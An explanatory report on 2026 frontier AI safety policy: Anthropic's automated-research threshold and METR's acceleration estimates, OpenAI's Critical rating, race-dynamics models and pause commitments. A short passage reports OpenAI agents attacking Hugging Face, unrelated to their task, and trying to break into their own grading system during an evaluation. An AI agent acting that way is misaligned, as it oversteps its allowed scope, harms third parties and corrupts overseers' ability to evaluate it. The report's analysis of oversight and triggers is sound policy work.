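To achieve an 81-fold total gain, researchers have to speed up by much more than a factor of two. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms must supply the other 81/3 = 27. Algorithms normally improve threefold, and 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, so they have to improve at three times their normal pace. Cotra (2026) puts the required factor at about 2 to 3 in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, after allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

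Researchers also need computing power to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labour and experimental computing power matter equally. The pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of each, so with no extra computing power, researchers must work four times as fast to double it and nine times as fast to triple it. Faster discovery also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Allowing for that, Cotra guesses that researchers at Anthropic may now need to work about ten times as fast as they would without AI. Staff informally report working about twelve times as fast.

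These figures are rough and assume that labour and experiments have equal weight. If experiments matter more, the required speed-up is larger. But the figures show how late the trigger would be met. If researchers worked four times as fast and discovery only doubled, overall progress would still fall short of Anthropic's threshold.

Anthropic has rewritten this threshold several times since adding it in October 2024. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) compares the actual pace of progress with the pace Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to the research. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, so a doubling that came from hiring or buying chips does not count. Version 3.4 (July 2026) also requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest pace Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed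 much. The trend must now also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas Version 3.1 required only that it "could".

Suppose good ideas become scarce, and the yearly scale-up would fall from 9x to 3x without AI, but AI keeps it at 9x. Two years at 3x equal one year at 9x, so progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI, which meets the April test of pace. But progress is no faster than before, so it fails the July test, which requires 81x a year, or two years of 9x growth in one.

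Anthropic made the July change to exclude this kind of case, arguing that if other factors keep slowing progress as fast as AI speeds it up, there is no reason to expect runaway acceleration. The threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which the company admits "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The argument is sound but incomplete. In the example, AI is already responsible for half the pace of research, and the company may already be losing track of what its AI systems do. Several measures Anthropic plans for this threshold address that danger, such as logging all critical development work and watching for suspicious behaviour by AI systems, and they would be useful even if the overall pace had not changed.

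The change took effect on July 8. Within months, Anthropic was arguing with METR about whether models it had on July 15 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic published plausible reasons for the change, but a company that makes a trigger harder to meet as it gets close to meeting it can expect people to wonder about its motives.

### How fast Anthropic was going

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment. Its staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October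 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index of general capability. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The right-hand column below applies Anthropic's example to these figures, assuming that the index measures the pace k.

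| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Yearly scale-up if normal is 9× |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 | 11× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 22× |
| METR's main measurement | 1.9 | 65× |
| Anthropic's threshold | 2 | 81× |
| Highest alternative analysis | 2.9 | 585× |

METR gives two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when other developers are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

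The people this trigger would restrain are also the best placed to notice that it has been met. Outsiders would have struggled to find the acceleration on their own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that public models alone are consistent with a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos model, and an otherwise steady pace. Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at 1.5 or more in the system card (the report of a model's test results) for Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 in the one for a Haiku model. The estimate rose to 1.9 when recent internal models were included.

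METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot examine most of the reasoning. Anthropic's reason was that the information could accelerate other developers, which is a legitimate worry in a race. But the redactions mean the public has to trust METR on whether AI caused the change, which is half of the threshold.

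### A disputed crossing

METR also reviewed Anthropic's public report from August, which described a large speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

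In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July 15 models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by then. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR's main complaint was therefore about candour, because a reader of the public report would have thought Anthropic was safely below the threshold when its own estimate was almost at it.

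Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Writing in a personal capacity the day after the assessment appeared, she read the published figures as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's position changed over two weeks in the filings for its planned share sale. On October 26 it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it admitted that this had happened before, and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said it had met the threshold. It said it based this judgment on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

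The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had met the threshold, but was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the threshold covers a pace that Anthropic observes "or" expects. Including expectations is sensible because, if progress is running at 81× a year, a company that takes three months to notice has scaled up threefold in the meantime.

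But a forecast is difficult to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not publish them. Forecasters can also be badly wrong. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If Anthropic's staff had made the same forecast, the threshold would not have been met until measurements showed that the speed-up had already happened.

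Much of this argument was about whether a number was slightly above or below 2, when nobody could measure it that precisely. A company could avoid this by deciding in advance how to treat uncertainty. If Anthropic had promised to act as soon as the top of the 95% confidence interval passed 2, METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would have triggered action. A rule based on the bottom of the interval would not have been triggered yet. The first rule would produce more false alarms, which is tolerable if the action is easy to reverse, such as a two-week stop for outside review.

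The crossing did not require Anthropic to stop anything. Under its plan for this threshold, the company does the following:

- It runs ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers.
- It keeps central logs of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for threats.
- It assesses the alignment of its models systematically, and tests its own methods for doing so.
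- It improves its internal testing until its staff find more ways past its safeguards than the outsiders in its bounty programmes.
- It publishes its findings, with review by at least one independent expert party.

An exit strategy could build on these. Anthropic also recommends that every developer at this point make a strong argument that no state or malicious employee could use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models could not cause one themselves. It says it cannot commit to meeting that standard alone. In the November 10 filing, it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

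A developer may not have long to respond to a warning. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation could easily fail, for example if experiments run short of computing power. But if a warning did come only a year ahead, a company that spent most of that year deciding how to respond would have little time left to act.

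### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

In 2026 OpenAI rated its GPT-6 models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest rating in its framework. Under the April 2025 version of the framework, a model earns this rating if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

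OpenAI restricts the release of a model rated "High". A model rated "Critical" also requires adequate safeguards during development, since the company's own staff or an intruder could misuse it, or the model could act on its own. Until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would meet the Critical standard, it must halt further development of any model rated Critical.

OpenAI nevertheless put GPT-6.2 Astra on sale in November. Under the April 2025 text, it could do so only if it had already specified the Critical safeguards and judged its own sufficient. The rating therefore halts development only until the company finishes its safety standards. After that, OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are good enough. The company showed that it will hold back a model when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that autumn after poor results in alignment tests.

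A halt that ends when adequate safeguards exist gives the developer a good reason to prepare them early. But a company could also write a weak standard to avoid stopping. To judge whether the trigger worked, an outsider would need information that a published rating doesn't provide: when OpenAI wrote its Critical standard, whether development stopped before then, and what evidence showed that the safeguards met the standard.

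### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. Nobody had asked them to, and the target was unrelated to their task. Amodei describes a swarm whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to break into the system grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

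The halting clauses in the table above offered little guidance, because they depend on how capable a model is or on whether a catastrophe is likely. An attack that happens during a test and does little damage fits neither condition well. OpenAI did pause parts of its frontier development that summer, but a company choosing its response after an incident is under pressure from customers, staff and the press.

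Amodei thinks every frontier developer should respond to an incident at another developer as if it had happened to them. If companies wrote that into their plans, a serious failure at one would trigger action at all of them. That would be considerably better than the usual arrangement, which lets rivals treat the failure as someone else's and use the time to catch up. But each company would depend on the others to report their incidents honestly, and a company might be slower to report one if it expected the report to halt the whole industry.

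The incident was also more serious than the small amount of damage suggests, given what Amodei fears a more capable swarm could do. An incident trigger should therefore depend on what the agents tried to do. Alder, for instance, could promise to stop running a model within a day if its agents knowingly attack any system outside their test, even if the attack fails. It could also promise to restart the model only after it has found the cause and outside testers have checked the repair.

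Cotra considers METR's estimate of acceleration much more important evidence about AI risk than the attack. Engineers can investigate the failure that the attack exposed and try to fix it, but the acceleration gives them less time to do so. Yet the attack led a company to pause some of its work within weeks, while Anthropic had announced no halt in response to the acceleration a month after METR reported it.

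## When stopping pays: models of the race

Even when a trigger for stopping is met, a developer still has to want to stop while its rivals carry on. Economists and philosophers have studied this choice with simple mathematical models. The models show which numbers the decision depends on, but nobody has those numbers, so the models can't settle whether a particular company should stop.

### The basic dilemma

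Suppose Alder and Birch each decide once whether to race or stop. The table shows what each outcome is worth to them, with Alder's figure first.

| | Birch stops | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder stops | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Alder races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Birch stops, Alder gets 4 by racing and 3 by stopping. If Birch races, Alder gets 2 by racing and 1 by stopping. Alder therefore races whatever Birch does, and Birch reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, though they would have got 3 each by both stopping. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

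The table leaves out the harm a disaster would do to both companies. Suppose that racing by one or both companies brings a 40% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If Birch stops, Alder then gets 2.4 by racing and 3 by stopping. If Birch races, Alder gets 1.2 by racing and 0.6 by stopping. Each company now does best by doing what the other does, so neither is tempted to race if it trusts the other to stop. With these payoffs, that temptation disappears once the chance of disaster passes 25%.

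In the table, the companies also choose only once. Real companies choose again every week and can respond to what they saw a rival do the week before. A company that has stopped can resume, so if Birch keeps racing, Alder loses the time it spent waiting but not necessarily the race.

### Two early models

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, kept the single choice but let each team decide how careful to be. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first, then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how hostile the teams are.

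Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ, so winning would be worth s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win would be worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore doesn't try to overtake if s is at most Δ/e, and the leader sets s = Δ/e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. A lead of 0.6 cuts the chance to 40%, which illustrates the usual argument that a lead lets a developer be careful.

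Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows anyone's capability, even its own. The chance is 33% if each team knows only its own capability. It is 42% if every team knows all the teams' capabilities, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. With five teams, the chance in this last case is 67%.

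*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) adds repeated rounds. Players who work unsafely move s times as fast as safe players, but run a risk p of losing everything they have gained. Some players start safely and then copy their opponent's last move. Over time, players imitate those who are doing well.

Suppose the final prize is much larger than the income along the way, and unsafe work reaches it s times as fast but loses it with probability p. Everyone would be better off if all worked safely rather than unsafely when p is above 1 − 1/s, but safe behaviour spreads only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, unsafe behaviour takes over even though everyone would gain from safety. Adding players who copy their opponents does not move the thresholds, presumably because a short race ends before retaliation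 has much effect. In long races, where income along the way matters more than the prize, safe and copying players do far better.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

The model that Fudenberg and Koh use to define pacing includes a shared disaster. Its two firms can also change speed at any moment, so they choose repeatedly and can resume after a pause. As before, g is the speed at which the safety threshold, the level of capability that safety can cope with, rises. Before any disaster, a firm's profit is

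e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, a firm earns about 5% more when it adds a tenth of a unit of capability, and about 3% less when its rival does. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and they take no other harm from it into account. Each firm maximizes its expected profit, discounting future profits at a rate r.

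Suppose two firms are level with each other and with the safety threshold. A racing firm adds one unit of capability a year, safety advances at half that speed (g = 0.5), and disaster occurs at a constant rate of λ a year whenever the leader is above the threshold. A firm that keeps pace with safety for two years ends up one unit short of where racing would have taken it, but it avoids two years of risk, or 2λ.

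If both firms pace, each loses α through its own slower growth and gains β because its rival is slower too. The net cost is α − β, or 0.2, so pacing together pays when λ is above 0.1. If one firm paces while the other races regardless, it loses the full α, or 0.5, so pacing alone pays only when λ is above 0.25. In general, the two cutoffs are

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

The paper's main theorem uses these cutoffs to divide the possibilities into three regions. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither firm can do better by changing only its own.

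- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. A firm that races from a level start earns at least what it would earn if both raced, whatever its rival does, and here that is more than pacing offers.
- Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Which one happens depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. Even against a rival that always races, a leader gains by slowing down for a while.

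When the risk grows with distance above the threshold, the theorem replaces λ with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing worth as much as it is under the growing risk.

### A worked example

Keep the same numbers and set r = 0.3. If both firms pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) = 0.1 a year, and the stream of future profit is worth

1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5,

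or five times a year's current profit. If both race, profits grow at 0.2 a year, but the chance of disaster works like an extra discount rate:

1/(r − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(0.1 + λ).

| λ | Chance of disaster in a year of racing | Both race | Both pace | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 6.7 | 5 | Racing |
| 0.12 | 11% | 4.5 | 5 | Either |
| 0.2 | 18% | 3.3 | 5 | Either |
| 0.3 | 26% | 2.5 | 5 | Pacing |

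The two values are equal at λ = 0.1. But each is the value of a joint outcome, which neither firm can choose alone. At λ = 0.2, both firms would be much better off pacing, yet if each expects the other to race, both will race. Racing stops being an equilibrium only above the second cutoff, λ = 0.25.

At λ = 0.05 the firms have no dilemma. Both would turn down a binding agreement to pace because racing is worth more to each of them, even though ten years of racing would bring a 39% chance of disaster. The public would lose far more in a disaster than the two firms' profits, so a pause can be well worth it for everyone else even when it is unprofitable for the firms. Better communication between the firms would not change that.

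Some leaders of AI companies talk as though they were in the middle region. A companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. If both meant it, the main obstacle for their companies is a lack of trust that competitors would also pause.

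The middle region has a width of (1 − g)β, so it is wider when rivals take more business from each other. If β were zero, pacing would be worthwhile for each firm alone whenever it was worthwhile for the two together. Faster safety research also favors pacing, because firms could advance faster without going above the threshold and so would give up less by pacing. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs would halve to 0.05 and 0.125, and at λ = 0.2 racing would no longer be an equilibrium.

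### Giving up a lead

Under the pacing strategy, when one firm is ahead, the follower races at full speed while the leader holds at the threshold, or pauses if it is already above it. Once the firms are level, they slow down together.

The follower's speed does no harm while it is behind, because the risk depends only on the more advanced firm. By waiting, the leader gives up its advantage in exchange for a rival that will slow down with it from then on. The follower has good reason to hurry, since waiting is less attractive to the leader when the follower is slow. But the leader must be confident that the follower will slow down when it draws level. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the rival never slows down, and a leader that waits for it before racing again gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 for racing throughout.

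The leader's willingness to wait also depends on the size of its lead. In the worked example with λ = 0.2, a leader at the threshold would let its rival catch up if its lead was about 2.1 years of racing or less. With a longer lead, it would race forever, because the extra profit from staying ahead would be worth more to it than safety. At λ = 0.12, the limit is only four months. Above the second cutoff, a leader at the threshold would give up a lead of any size.

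This is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found, because a lead brings different benefits in the two models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race ends when someone builds the AI, so a team that is far enough ahead can give up some of its lead to improve safety and still win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm earns income from its lead every day and loses that income if it lets the lead shrink.

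Real developers have both motives. Decker's argument that companies need a lead before they can take precautions fits the model with a finish line, and so does Anthropic's decision to make part of its promise to delay depend on how far ahead it is. But Anthropic and OpenAI sell competing products and are nearly level, so on the other model neither would lose much if both slowed down. A joint slowdown therefore looks more attainable than it would if one were two years ahead.

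A firm can also wait too long to stop. Suppose the two firms are level but already above the safety threshold. If they pause, the danger continues until safety catches up, and their profits don't grow in the meantime. In the example with λ = 0.2, both would pause if the wait was shorter than about 1.6 years. If it was longer, they would do better to keep racing and accept the risk. A trigger that fires late may therefore give companies less reason to obey it, even though the danger is at least as great as before.

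### Progress that rivals cannot see

In the analysis so far, each firm sees exactly what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose internal models stay hidden for a fixed time L before release and bring neither profit nor risk until then.

Suppose both firms have promised to pace, and each will race forever if it sees the other break the promise. If one firm secretly races and its rival finds out after a delay of L, the cheating firm gains L(1 − g) units of capability in the meantime. The rival then races too, but the cheating firm keeps its lead, and the extra profit from it, until disaster strikes. Keeping the promise is therefore more profitable than cheating only if L is below a threshold, L*.

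In the worked example, L* is about 4.6 years at λ = 0.2 but only eight months at λ = 0.12. Pacing fails below the first cutoff however short the delay, and can survive a delay of any length above the second. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the risk is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. With any delay, joint racing remains a possible outcome at every level of risk.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through embedded evaluators. Armstrong and colleagues find that information is dangerous, but in their model each team chooses only once, so a team that sees a careful rival can exploit that caution without facing a response. When firms can respond, a firm that keeps its promise is safer if rivals can see that it has. A developer would probably do best to let rivals see whether it has stopped training,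 but it has less reason to reveal that it is only two weeks ahead.

Visibility can backfire even when firms respond. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, and a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. If firms learn this instantly, both stop by a definite point, because each knows that the other will see it stop and then stop too. If they learn it slowly enough, both may race until disaster is certain.

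In the next version of the model, each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. One example is an extremely dangerous technology, for which λ = 1. If time is in years and news takes two years on average, both firms race until disaster when each thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that its rival is willing to stop. Between 9% and 17%, they may both stop at once or both race forever. Above 17%, racing forever becomes steadily less likely as that percentage rises.

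If the average delay falls to 15 months, these limits move to about 11% and 13%. Firms with 10% trust could stop together when news was slower, but can't at this delay. With faster news, each firm loses less by racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, and if both wait for proof, neither stops. Firms with little trust in each other may therefore need to agree on a date to stop together, as well as a way to check.

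A permanent stop also changes the effect of any danger that remains afterwards. If all firms still face some risk after they have all stopped, stopping only prevents that risk from growing further. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms then respond to how fast the risk is growing rather than how high it is. A high but steady risk can even prolong the race, because firms that expect to lose everything anyway have little to protect.

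### States choosing a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask whether a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all economically important work, could be in a country's own interest. In their model, two states each choose once between racing and a moratorium. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of the system, while one that chose the moratorium has none. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival that wins safely is worth 1 − W, so W measures the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states suffer a loss of C.

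Let P be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and let B = 0.15/σ, where σ measures how uncertain the outcome of the race is. If its rival pauses, a state pauses too when

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−B))P − 1.

If its rival races, it pauses anyway when

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^B − 1)P − 1.

For two equally capable states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Both states race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each wants to do what the other does, and above 8.9 both pause. A smaller advantage for the winner or more uncertainty about who will win lowers both thresholds. With σ = 0.2, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

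If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races. With a lead of 0.2 and σ = 0.1, this happens when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The leader pauses because it will probably win even at the slower pace, while the laggard races because it has no real chance otherwise. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lead encourages caution because the race is a single contest for a prize.

In this model, a state that chooses the moratorium can still win, and is only at a disadvantage against a state that races. A country that actually stopped could not win while it was stopped, so the model probably makes pausing alone look better than it is.

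Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, pointing to open letters, opinion polls and the new AI safety institutes. These are evidence of concern, but not of how governments weigh C against W. Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead suggests at least one senior official puts W far above C.

### Two firms timing a release

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) studies the narrower choice of when to release a model already in development. Two firms start at the same time, and their models get better and safer the longer they work on them, though each extra month adds less. The first to release gets a share m of the market, which is more than half, and the second gets the rest. Each firm would like to wait, but would rather release just before its rival.

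A firm stops gaining from waiting once releasing first earns as much as following the rival with a better model. In Qi's main example, m is 70%, quality at time t is 1 − e^(−t) and the discount rate is 0.1. A firm with no rival would release at t = 2.40, at 91% of maximum quality. With two firms, the first release comes at t = 0.38, at 32% of maximum quality. The best time for society is t = 2.64. More competitors would make the first release even earlier.

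Qi concludes that both firms release at 0.38. This is doubtful, because by the example's own numbers, a firm whose rival is releasing at that moment would earn more by waiting and going second. Still, whether a firm leads or follows, it would earn about two thirds more if both waited until 2.40. A promise to wait can achieve this if rivals can see and punish a breach, but firms ignore a promise that is only talk.

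Surprisingly, a compulsory waiting period before release can lower quality. Suppose a firm must announce that its model is finished, freeze it and then wait before releasing it. The firms then race to announce. If the wait is 0.19, half the usual development time, they announce at 0.19 instead of 0.38. The release date stays the same, but quality drops from 32% to 17%. If firms can keep improving their models during the wait, the delay raises quality instead.

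Qi assumes that more development makes a model less harmful, whereas Fudenberg and Koh assume that greater capability makes it more dangerous unless safety keeps up. Qi's assumption suits a company tempted to release a chatbot before finishing its tests, but not one deciding whether to train a more capable successor, which might be dangerous even if nobody releases it.

### What the models cannot show

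Nobody knows how likely disaster is. In the worked example, firms refuse to pace when the chance of disaster is 5% a year and may pace when it is 11%, but no existing test of an AI model can distinguish between those two figures. The 15% in Roussel and colleagues' model is loosely based on expert surveys. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also tries 25%, and notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%. Gan's model cannot reproduce the race it is meant to explain when the chance is below about 12%.

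Most of the models have two players, while the real race has at least three companies near the front and others some months behind. Gan's model has three AI companies that choose how much of their computing power to use for making models more capable. When all three use half, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule that cut this share almost to nothing would lower the chance to 6%. If only one company cut back that far, the other two would reduce their share from 50% to 35%, and the chance would fall to 57%. One company cutting back alone would thus achieve about 27% of the risk reduction from the common rule.

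Even that figure depends on how the companies share the danger. Gan assumes that each company creates a third of it, so one that nearly stops removes most of its third. The chance would already fall to about 61% even if the others did not respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most advanced firm creates danger, so a company that stops while level with a racing rival removes none. For a company thinking of stopping alone, how the danger is shared may matter more than anything else in the models. Stopping would remove little risk if its rivals had similar AI systems with similar flaws, but it would remove any danger particular to the company's own systems, such as agents that escape.

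More companies usually raise the chance of catastrophe. In Gan's main case, it is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four. But it would fall sharply if every company published its capability research immediately, because nobody could then get ahead. In practice, publication would be slower and less complete, and it would also help foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out.

The firms in these models also agree about the danger. Suppose instead that Alder believes λ is 0.3 and Birch believes it is 0.05. Birch will race no matter what Alder offers, because it thinks racing is worth more than joint pacing. To Alder, Birch looks just like the rival in *Racing to Ruin* that never stops. Promises and outside checks would not change Birch's mind, but evidence about the danger might. Alder could therefore gain by sharing what it knows about how its own AI models fail, even with a competitor.

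Managers also care about things other than profit. A chief executive who expects to die in the disaster, or who cares about the public, sees it as far worse than the company losing its income. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace if they took social losses into account. A chief executive's strong desire to be first would make pacing harder.

People's behaviour also varies more than the equations allow. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), people and AI models played a repeated race between two companies. Unsafe work always earned a higher payoff in the current round but added to a risk that accumulated over time. The people's strategies varied more than those of the AI models, which tended towards extremes. To judge whether a rival would follow it into a pause, a developer therefore needs to consider who runs the rival and how they have behaved before, as well as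 what the rival would lose by pausing.

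## Promises to stop that depend on competitors

A developer that won't stop alone while its rivals race may still make a competitor-contingent commitment, which is a promise to delay or add safeguards only if competitors are in a stated position. Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause with commitments of this kind in February 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have clauses that depend on what other developers do.

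### How Anthropic's pledge changed

In September 2023, Anthropic promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training or delay releases whenever it could build more capable models faster than it could make them safe. Anthropic sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, each stricter than the last. A model that reached a certain capability needed the safeguards of the matching level, and Anthropic would stop if they weren't ready.

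Anthropic's pledge always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the AI governance research institute GovAI, traces it through the early versions. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Anthropic made it much broader in October 2024. If another frontier developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because the risk it added would be small. It would then admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

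Few people seem to have paid attention to the exception. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described the policy as a "public commitment" not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic removed that wording in Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Amodei and the board approved the new version unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

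Anthropic kept all the safeguards it already had. Williams and Freund think the important change is the starting point for future ones. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors were careless. Now it starts from looser ones and will tighten them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. This matters most when Anthropic can't tell how careful its competitors are, because the strict safeguards would still apply under the old policy but not under the new one.

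Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8 and was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on December 2.

### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) mainly argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company pauses to build safeguards while others continue with weak ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

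Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME magazine that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported. In a longer extract from the interview, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Kaplan says that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and describes a situation in which others go ahead and Anthropic is adding no risk of its own.

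When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it also gave practical reasons. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the tests didn't show that they were dangerous. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models came out before the studies ended. Some later safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. The research institute RAND has judged the highest of its own standards for protecting models from theft "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining the later safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

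Williams and Freund mention another problem with the old pledge. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold forces a company to pause, the company has a good reason not to declare it.

The argument that a pause lets the least careful developers set the pace is a good reason to refuse an open-ended pause, but a weak one for refusing a short pause. If Anthropic had stopped for two months in late 2026, OpenAI would have moved ahead, and OpenAI is not obviously the least careful developer. The best open-weight model was about three months behind, so its maker would not have caught up with Anthropic. A year-long pause by Anthropic alone would have been very different, because it would have lasted much longer than that three-month gap.

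Kaplan's point about adding no risk may be true of misuse that rivals' models make just as easy, but it is false of accidents with a company's own systems. Suppose each of four companies has a 5% chance a year of losing control of its AI agents and causing a disaster, independently of the others. The chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%.

With three companies the danger is 14.3%, so a company that stops removes nearly a quarter of it. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was this kind of danger, because it did not depend on what other companies were doing.

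Even for misuse, marginal-risk reasoning can lead every company to carry on, although the danger would disappear if they all stopped.

### The three cases in Appendix A

Anthropic lists its commitments that depend on competitors in Appendix A of Version 3.4. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross the company's threshold for automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
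|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic in the lead.** It has a highly capable model or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe | Yes, until it can make that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
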